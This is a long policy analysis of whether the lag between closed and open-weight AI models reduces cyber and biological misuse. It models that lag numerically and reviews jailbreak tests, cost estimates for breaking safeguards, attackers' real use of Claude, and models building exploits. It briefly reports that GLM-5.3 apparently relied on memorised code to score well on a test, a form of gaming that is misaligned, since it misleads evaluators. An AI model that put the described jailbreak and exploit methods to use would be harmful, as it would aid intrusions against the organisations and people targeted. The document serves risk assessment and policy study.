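In 2024, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, warned that governments rarely give up powers they have gained, but he still wanted them to monitor AI's abilities and effects systematically (quoted in Willison, 2024).

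### Where the sceptics disagree

In his April essay, Lambert calls the lag, which he puts at 6 to 18 months, "a total blessing" because it lets people see what the most advanced systems can do while a useful open ecosystem grows behind them. Most measurements from 2026 are shorter than that, and he does not say how short the lag could become before it stopped being a blessing. He is sceptical of bans and alarm, but he accepts much of the window argument's reasoning about time.

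Saxe's position is less clear. About a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June, he called it "the real security emergency". Until then, he explained, attackers who wanted the best AI agents had to use closed services, which kept records. Even attackers who got past the refusals risked exposing their methods and targets to a later investigation. Saxe thinks this risk had helped limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months, and that GLM-5.2 removed it. Yet in his 1 July post, he wrote that the sky was not falling.

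The two statements are compatible if the first is about what attackers had become able to do and the second about what they had done so far. But Saxe's account of those nine months is evidence for the window argument, because the lag kept attackers on services where someone might be watching. He complains that the United States wasted the opportunity by keeping Mythos from most defenders.

Uren's hacker is a difficult case for Saxe's confidence in monitoring. He used closed models in more than 1,000 sessions, and they rarely refused once he claimed to be running an authorised security test. Researchers identified him from files on a server he was using for his attacks, where he had also edited his CV. But he was careless, and his case does not show how many others avoided closed models because their use would be recorded. Nobody has published a count of those people.

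The sceptics also disagree about restrictions on closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan write that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. Saxe thinks the government was wrong to hold back Mythos and GPT-5.6 even briefly. He told ChinaTalk that defenders had been using AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers mostly relied on deceiving people and on known flaws.

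Perhaps the most important disagreement is over how quickly criminals adopt new tools. Kapoor and Narayanan say that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. Saxe says there is no reason to expect a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte, and he thinks slow adoption may be part of why the damage has been small so far. Getting a model a few months later may hardly matter if gangs need a year or more to change how they work, but the lag largely determines when the attacks begin if they can use the model at once.

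## How to calculate what a delay is worth

Some critics say that jailbreaks are easy, and others say that hackers hardly need AI. Either claim could be true without the other. We can see how much each one matters by splitting the value of a delay into its parts and putting numbers on them.

### What a release adds to existing risk

The usual starting point is marginal risk, the extra harm a release causes beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. Narayanan was among the authors, as were employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have an interest in openness. One of their own examples is the use of AI to find software flaws:

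1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers and free break-in toolkits.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for people who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools, the internet or closed models. In early 2024 the authors knew of no malicious users who had automated the search for flaws with an open model.
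5. Ask how easily defenders could counter any added risk. They can run the same models on their own code.
6. State the assumptions, in this case that defenders will keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open-weight models was low for finding software flaws, but considerable for faked sexual images of real people. The first conclusion predates models that can break into a simulated company network by themselves.

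Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The most common gap was at the fourth step, where four studies had no evidence of marginal risk and two had only some. One bioweapons study, for instance, did not compare a model's help with what people could find online or get from a jailbroken closed model. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right. Two and a half years later, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not make these comparisons systematically.

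The result also depends on the baseline. If ten open-weight releases in a row each add 10 units of monthly harm, each looks minor compared with the one before, but together they add 100. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this effect and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. An open-weight release could therefore make closed models less safe too.

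Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by withholding it. Anyone valuing a delay has to add both.

### A formula with invented numbers

The formula below is a simple illustration, not a published model, and its units are arbitrary:

**V = L × (s × M − D) + P**

| Term | Meaning | Favourable case | Sceptical case | Objection that changes it |
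|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Lag in months | 5 | 5 | Open models catch up quickly (lowers L) |
| M | Extra harm per month if the capability were openly available | 100 | 40 | The real obstacles lie outside the model (lowers M) |
| s | Share of M that closed safeguards stop | 0.6 | 0.3 | Closed safeguards leak (lowers s) |
| D | Harm per month that defenders shut out of the capability could have prevented | 20 | 15 | Open models help defenders (raises D) |
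| P | Later harm avoided by preparation finished during the lag | 150 | 20 | Defenders waste the time (lowers P) |
| V | Value of the delay | 350 | 5 | |

In the favourable case, safeguards prevent 60 units of harm a month, but defenders who lack access fail to prevent 20 units that they otherwise would have, so each month of lag prevents a net 40 units. A five-month lag therefore prevents 200 units, and preparation adds another 150, for a total of 350.

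In the sceptical case, safeguards stop only 12 units of harm a month, while defenders lose 15. Each month of lag therefore does 3 units of net harm, or 15 over the five months. Preparation adds 20 units of benefit, so the delay is worth 5 overall. All of that value comes from preparation, and without it the delay would have made people worse off.

Changing one number at a time shows how much each objection matters. In the favourable case, the value is 350. Lowering s to 0.3 reduces it to 200, lowering M to 40 reduces it to 170, and lowering P to 20 reduces it to 220. The objections about safeguards and obstacles overlap. Separately they reduce the value by 150 and 180, but together they reduce it by only 240, because leaky safeguards matter less when there is less harm to stop.

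The harm stopped and the loss to defenders both grow in proportion to the length of the lag. So a critic who says the lag is too short to hold attackers back must accept that it is also too short to set defenders back much, unless D is well above s × M.

M is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. A 1 in 10,000 monthly chance of an attack that does a million units of harm adds 100 to M, as much as everything else combined in the favourable case. Most years would pass without such an attack, so incident records would not show the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

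The formula leaves out anything that is hard to express as harm from attacks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies.

### When a delay only moves the harm

The formula counts harm that safeguards stop during the lag as avoided, but that harm may only be postponed, depending on when defenders start work.

Suppose that a new hacking ability does 100 units of harm a month once it is openly available, that safeguards on closed models prevent all of that harm until then, and that defenders need 12 months to make the ability harmless. If defenders start work only when the open-weight model comes out, they face 12 months of attacks, or 1,200 units of harm. A five-month lag between the closed and open-weight models delays that harm without reducing it. If defenders start when the closed model appears, they finish five months of work before the attacks begin and face only seven months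 of attacks, or 700 units.

A constant lag therefore reduces the total only if defences improve in the meantime. P is a further reduction, and it is easy to exaggerate. It should count a later attack only if defenders needed the lag to prevent it, for instance to fix a flaw that criminals would otherwise have found first.

Delaying harm has some value in itself, because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a much fuller model of the same problem and discounts future harm at 35% a year. At that rate, harm that comes five months later counts for about 14% less, compared with only 2% less at a rate of 5% a year.

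AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the lag an "adaptation buffer". She argues that the cost of reproducing any given capability falls so fast that the capability will eventually be widely available, and that what matters is how much people prepare before then. She supports modest delays, but also suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In the 12-month example, defenders who started three months before the closed model appeared would cut the harm from 700 to 400. Extending the lag by three months would have the same effect, but legitimate users would also wait longer for the open-weight model.

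### Attempts to use realistic numbers

Commey gives a formula for the chance that an early-access scheme works. Defenders have to put protection in place before the public release, and before attackers get an equivalent model in some other way, such as theft or a foreign release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

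**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)**

In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute. With a five-month window, defenders who need about five months on average have a 55% chance of finishing in time, and those who need two years have a 16% chance. If attackers need only three months and defenders need two years, the defenders' chance is one in nine even with an unlimited window. In that case, speeding up the defenders does much more good than extending the delay.

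Commey also separates attackers by their resources. When a company withholds a model, a state that already has an equivalent loses nothing, but defenders who don't have one are deprived of it. An amateur with no other source gains the full benefit of an open release. A single value for M or s doesn't capture this difference between attackers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts dollar figures on M and s for hacking. It estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion of harm a year with open weights, $67.9 billion through a public service, $39.3 billion through a service with safety filters, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers had access. Compared with open weights, filters would stop about 71% of the harm and vetting more than 99%. By these figures, a five-month lag behind a filtered service would avoid about $40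 billion of harm, before adjusting for D or P.

That figure is very weak evidence. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the inputs themselves. For example, they assume that a model does twice as much harm with open weights as it would as a public service. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They give two conflicting estimates of the chance that a full attack on a company network succeeds, 60% and 8.4%, and don't resolve the conflict. They also set the benefit to defenders at zero.

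The choice of baseline also inflates the $40 billion. By the paper's own estimate, about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion would arise even from models that cannot complete an attack on a company network, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Existing open models already help with these crimes, so a lag cannot delay that help. If we count only the more advanced break-ins, the five-month lag would be worth about $11 billion.

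It may take a long time to get better inputs. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the weights closed was the best policy in 8% of them when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges, and in 32% when they varied over wide ones.

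### Whether the objections fit together

If AI models do little for attackers, it is not obvious why they would do much for defenders. Both sides search the same software for the same flaws, so a model too weak to help one will often be too weak to help the other. The sceptical case in the table only partly reflects this. M is 60% lower than in the favourable case, but D is only 25% lower. If D had also fallen by 60%, to 8, the delay would have been worth 40 instead of 5.

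Critics can reply that a lack of staff limits defenders more than attackers. A defender has to check everything and rarely has enough people to do it, while an attacker needs only one way in and, if Saxe is right, can usually find one already. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. They also concede that attackers had the advantage for a while when internet worms were new, and that teenagers could take down leading shopping sites.

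This reply is weaker when attackers already have more flaws than they need, because fixing more of them prevents few attacks. D measures attacks prevented, so it would be small even if the model found thousands of flaws. The reply is stronger for the basic weaknesses that Saxe wants defenders to fix, because closing those keeps attackers out.

D also counts only defenders who cannot use the closed model, and most defenders can pay for it. The loss is large only if the developer restricts access or the safeguards block legitimate work, as happened when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. And if organisations take years to adopt new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, few of the excluded defenders would have used an open model within five months. A later start may still mean that they finish adopting it later.

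Safeguards can obstruct honest users while stopping few attackers. A defender could use the same jailbreak as a criminal, but a hospital or a bank is unlikely to break its supplier's rules, and a criminal will break them readily. That makes s low and D high, the worst combination for the value of a delay.

The call for resilience, by contrast, can strengthen the case for a delay. Many of the measures Toner suggests, such as planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, do not need AI, so they can help defenders even if AI itself does little for defence. Because these measures take time, critics who expect governments to complete them should value the lag more. Critics can dismiss the lag if they expect governments to fail, but they should then expect more harm when the open-weight model arrives.

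The objections are easier to reconcile if each capability is considered separately. In biology, a critic can believe without contradiction that the need for laboratory skill keeps M low and that open models offer defenders little, so nearly all the value of a delay comes from P. In hacking, M and D could both be high, and the value of a delay then depends on whether safeguards stop criminals more often than they hinder defenders.

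## Whether the safeguards on closed models hold

If attackers already get what they want from closed models, the lag does not delay them, and an open-weight release some months later only gives them a cheaper copy of a tool they have. If this objection is right, s in the formula, the share of the extra harm that closed safeguards stop, is close to zero. Testers and criminals have both shown that s is below one, but how far below varies a great deal between developers and between kinds of attacker.

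### What it takes to break them

Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Raconteur reports that across 22 anonymised models AISI counted 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about one for every 29 attempts, pooled over strong and weak models, and no model withstood every attempt.

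Newer models have fared no better against AISI's experts. The experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) appears to describe the same jailbreak, and reports that the team also got another system, whose name The New York Times agreed to withhold, to give a full recipe for a lethal mixture.

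OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through several rounds of testing. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and the model seemed no less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

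Breaking the safeguards now takes more effort, at least for the best-defended requests. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, asking each for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI thinks a novice would need far longer. Other kinds of request have much weaker protection. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies leads AISI's team of attackers, which found that more capable models are barely harder to break, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

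These hours are a rough guide to what a real attacker would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could immediately see how the filters had classified each message, none of which an outsider can do. On the other hand, AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the creation of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and expert hours matter less if attackers can do the same.

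FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against them, then calculated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5 would cost $58 across all domains, or $24 for hacking alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

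FAR.AI failed to break a model that AISI broke within hours. Both results are plausible, because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who uses known types of attack, while AISI's experts develop new ones and could see the defences. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The $14,000 figure is therefore an estimate of what an amateur would pay, and a skilled attacker might pay less.

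### The best results for the defence

Fable 5 has done well in the tests published so far. Before its launch in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. An outside bug bounty, which paid people to report weaknesses, ran for over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak either, according to Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. A hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

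The bypass that Amazon reported, which led the White House to restrict the model, was narrow. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back on sale, but it says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

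OpenAI also reports progress. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that came with a jailbreak in the company's own tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms then attacked the model and its filters together, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI chose those firms and has worked with them for years. Its own staff, who could read the model's reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI then added mitigations.

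Much of the protection comes from filters outside the model. During automated testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that completely defeated the model's own refusals. When the filters monitored without blocking, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, nearly the same share as an unrestricted model. When the filters blocked, it solved 10.0%, and after further changes it solved none. OpenAI's automated searches for jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. Few criminals could match that, but a new type of attack might need far less computing.

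The filters are better at catching dangerous biology than dangerous hacking. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology and 80.6% of the dangerous hacking. AISI suggests that one reason for such a difference is that a filter can be strict about requests with few harmless uses. Biology safeguards did less well in an outside test. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that the nonprofit SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it tested the earlier model, SecureBio also warned that the answers that get through can vary widely in risk.

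### Attackers who got through

Real attackers have used closed models too. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 targets and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Saxe cites both cases as early examples of people managing AI agents through the stages of a break-in.

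These cases rule out an s of one. They also show the provider's second line of defence, because Anthropic noticed both operations and banned the accounts. In the espionage case, it spent about ten days tracing the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them, but some victims had already lost data. A ban also only stops the use of an account, and nobody outside the group knows whether it gave up, opened new accounts or moved to another model.

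Both campaigns also predate much of the current protection. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was adding "probes", which monitor a model's internal activity for signs of misuse while it writes, and expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. But the hacker in Addis Ababa whom Uren describes met few refusals, even though he used newer models than those in Anthropic's two cases.

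We can't work out s from cases like these, because providers can disclose only the campaigns they catch. Nobody can count the campaigns they miss, or the people who gave up after a few refusals. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private server never appears in a provider's records, so closed models will look worse in any list of known misuse.

Attackers can also use stolen accounts. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group that had collected customers' exposed login details, used them to access AI services, and resold that access with instructions for producing illicit images. Filters still apply to a stolen account, but the provider doesn't know who is making the requests, and a ban locks out the victim while the reseller switches to another stolen login.

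A stolen account is most valuable if its owner has trusted access, meaning that the provider has vetted the owner and loosened the safeguards. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's trusted-access scheme for security work. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and it keeps monitoring users with trusted access. Still, as trusted access expands to more defenders, there will be more such accounts to steal.

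### Open and closed models side by side

Even a poor safeguard on a closed model may be better than what an attacker faces on an open one. Several organisations have compared the two, and all of them have some stake in the result.

| Tester | Interest | Open-weight result | Closed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues | Work for Anthropic, which sells Claude | Simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time | The same attacks failed on Claude with safeguards on |
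| SaferAI | Safety nonprofit that opposes open release of dangerous capabilities | GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test |
| CAISI | US government body that assesses Chinese models | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit-development tasks | US models answered fewer sensitive biology questions, and in less detail |
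| Davies | Works for AISI, a UK government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation | About 15 times easier to break than closed models | Five hours for biology, 10 minutes for other harmful content |

Anthropic has the clearest conflict of interest, since Fasano and colleagues were testing a competitor's product. They also used simple attacks, which Anthropic's defences should withstand, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude would do against experts. But testers who sell no models found a gap in the same direction.

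CAISI's results are more mixed than the others. It gave 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, which ask for a working exploit without mentioning a crime. This helps explain why SaferAI, as The Next Web reported, saw no refusals. An attacker has little reason to announce a criminal purpose, so the exploit tasks are closer to real misuse.

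All of these tests used only prompts, and CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that doing this to GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about 20 times what FAR.AI needed to break Grok 4.5. A poorly defended closed model can therefore be cheaper to misuse than an open-weight one. But someone who strips GLM-5.3 keeps the modified model for good, while xAI can block a Grok jailbreak or close the user's account at any time if it is monitoring for misuse.

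### What a leaky safeguard still does

OpenAI does not count on stopping every harmful answer. When it released GPT-5.6, it argued that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required rises rapidly if an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for each one. It makes a similar argument about biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems specific to their work.

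If OpenAI's monitor catches 80.6% of dangerous hacking answers and each block is independent of the others, an attacker who needs five answers in a row will get all five about once in 3,600 attempts. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because whatever lets the first answer through will probably let the others through too. The attacker then only has to worry about OpenAI fixing the jailbreak or banning them.

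Developers can fix jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic had a filter for Amazon's technique less than three weeks after the government stepped in, and it has since opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. OpenAI has a response team on call around the clock. Bans depend on patterns of behaviour over time. When an account passes certain thresholds, OpenAI reviews it automatically, and sometimes by hand, and can restrict or close it. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

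These obstacles work best against casual misusers, who have little money, little skill at writing jailbreaks and often an account in their own name. A few refusals may be enough to stop them. An attacker can still switch to a weaker model, and FAR.AI thinks many would try several before giving up.

An organised gang is harder to deter, because spending $14,000 on a jailbreak makes sense for someone who demands $500,000 from a single victim. Several gangs could share the cost, though each extra user makes the developer more likely to notice and fix the weakness. The risk of leaving records may deter gangs more than the price. Saxe believes this risk deterred them before GLM-5.2 came out, but the extortion case shows that it does not deter everyone.

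States have the least to fear from these safeguards. They can pay experts, replace banned accounts and tolerate being named in a company's report. Some will have comparable models of their own, in which case, as Commey points out, they lose nothing when another is withheld. The espionage group lost access to Claude only after it had broken into some of its targets.

A jailbreak also matters only for abilities that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further than existing tools scores 0, however easy or general it is. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of software, would have been serious in December 2021. Today the same answer would score 0, because every scanner can find the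 flaw. By this reasoning, breaking a closed model stops mattering much once an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI defends safeguards as a way to delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, and accepts that they will not prevent all misuse.

### A defensible range for s

Since M counts harm, s must be an average weighted by how much harm each kind of attacker would do. Nobody has measured those weights. The table shows one set of guesses for hacking, with a low and a high value of s for each kind of attacker.

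| Attacker | Share of the extra harm | Low s | High s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Criminal groups | 60% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| States | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| All attackers | 100% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The values for casual misusers are high because the best filters stop most direct requests and getting around them takes money or skill. The range for criminal groups is wide because little is known about how often they get past the safeguards or are deterred from trying. This range also affects the total the most. If criminal groups did 80% of the harm and the other two groups 10% each, the range for s would hardly change, running from 0.32 to about 0.68. If states did most of the harm, s would be much lower.

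These values apply only if the dangerous ability is confined to the models with the best safeguards. That may be true at first, but a second closed developer with weaker safeguards could catch up before any open-weight model does. If that happened three months into a five-month lag and s then dropped to 0.1, s would average between 0.24 and 0.43 over the whole lag. For hacking, then, any value from about a quarter to two thirds is defensible. The 71% that Anterola and colleagues assume for a filtered service is a little too high, and zero is clearly too low.

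For biology, a range of 0.5 to 0.9 seems reasonable while only the best-defended developers have the ability. Filters are stronger for biology, and the people Amodei worries about most are novices who would need a lot of help. The same drop would follow if a developer with weak safeguards caught up. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 also worked on biology.

If a company gives a model only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, s could exceed 0.9 as long as nobody steals the weights or a trusted account. This restriction also raises D, because it shuts out most defenders along with the attackers.

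For an ordinary closed release, the range of s for hacking is wide enough that each month of lag could prevent more harm than it causes, or less. In the favourable case, where M is 100 and D is 20, lag prevents more harm than it causes if s is above 0.2, which is true across the whole range. In the sceptical case, where M is 40 and D is 15, s has to be above 0.375. Safeguards as good as Fable's might achieve that, but safeguards as weak as Grok's almost certainly would not.

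## Whether AI models are what limits cyberattacks

How good the safeguards need to be depends on M, the extra harm attackers would do each month if anyone could use the capability. For hacking, M is large only if a model gives attackers something they lack. Sceptics doubt that it does, because criminals already have plenty of ways to break into computers.

A profitable attack has roughly six stages. The attacker finds a software flaw, builds an exploit for it, gets the exploit to a victim, moves from the first machine through the rest of the network, turns the access into money and avoids arrest. The bottleneck is whichever stage limits how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each attack, 20 of them on the exploit. A model that wrote exploits instantly would let the gang attack 25% more often, while a model that halved the work at every stage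 would double the number of attacks. The exploit-writing model would also let a gang with nobody able to write exploits carry out a kind of attack it could not before.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

Current models help most at the first two stages. Mythos Preview found 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). But raw findings still need sorting. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that when CyberGym researchers searched 60 software projects with older models, they got 759 crashes and, after checking by hand, confirmed nine new flaws.

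Tests can also exaggerate a model's skill at finding flaws. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on its memory of the code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, but it helps less with flaws that were already in the original.

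Building the exploit used to be the harder part, and Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes it as the step that depended most on scarce expertise. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, turned flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic. By June, Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security fixes and 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Working backwards from the fixes, the model built eight working exploits for Firefox and, without the source code, eight for Windows that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It had a first demonstration for one Windows flaw within 31 minutes, and the slowest exploit took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

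Academic researchers found a lower success rate on a larger set of flaws. *ExploitGym* contains 898 tasks based on real flaws, and each gives the model an input that triggers the flaw. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). Both models failed on most of the flaws, but an attacker can often choose which flaw to use, so 157 working exploits are very useful even if the other 741 attempts fail.

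Open-weight models reached a similar level within months. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview built 56. Government testers, who sell no competing model, also found a large advance. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

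### Six versions of Firefox

These tests mostly give the model a flaw, or a fix the testers have picked out. Epoch AI ran an experiment that came closer to a real attack. It studied the patch gap, the time between when a fix for a software flaw becomes visible and when users have it installed. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it releases the version that contains them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements.

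KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the experimenters gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave no further help. The model had to recognise which changes mattered for security, choose which flaws to exploit and build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

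*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. No provider refused or blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

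The attack was less routine than six successes out of six suggest. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of that, but the first working attack would probably still cost much more than $1,000. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Someone repeating the attack now would have to find a replacement, and the experiment does not show how hard that would be.

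Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome and none worked, though they think better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. But Anthropic reported that the smaller Flash version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a news summary written by AI. The two results need not conflict, because the cost of an exploit depends heavily on whether the model starts from a known flaw and how many of the browser's protections it has to defeat.

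### Moving through the network

Such an exploit gives the attacker some files or a single machine. A gang that wants to lock a whole company's systems has to get much further. AISI's simulated 32-step attack, The Last Ones, covers this stage and starts with the attacker already inside the network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 later finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

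The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real company hard to attack. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts. At a bank, an agent that set off alerts might lose its access long before step 32. The result probably applies better to a small firm with no security staff. But weak defences cannot explain all of the progress, because GPT-6 Astra has solved a range with stronger security.

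Irregular's test is more recent evidence on open-weight models. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents, and each requires the model to choose an attack route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. A gang could not rely on the model to succeed against a particular company, but it could use the model against many companies and pursue the attacks that went well.

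### Victims, payment and arrest

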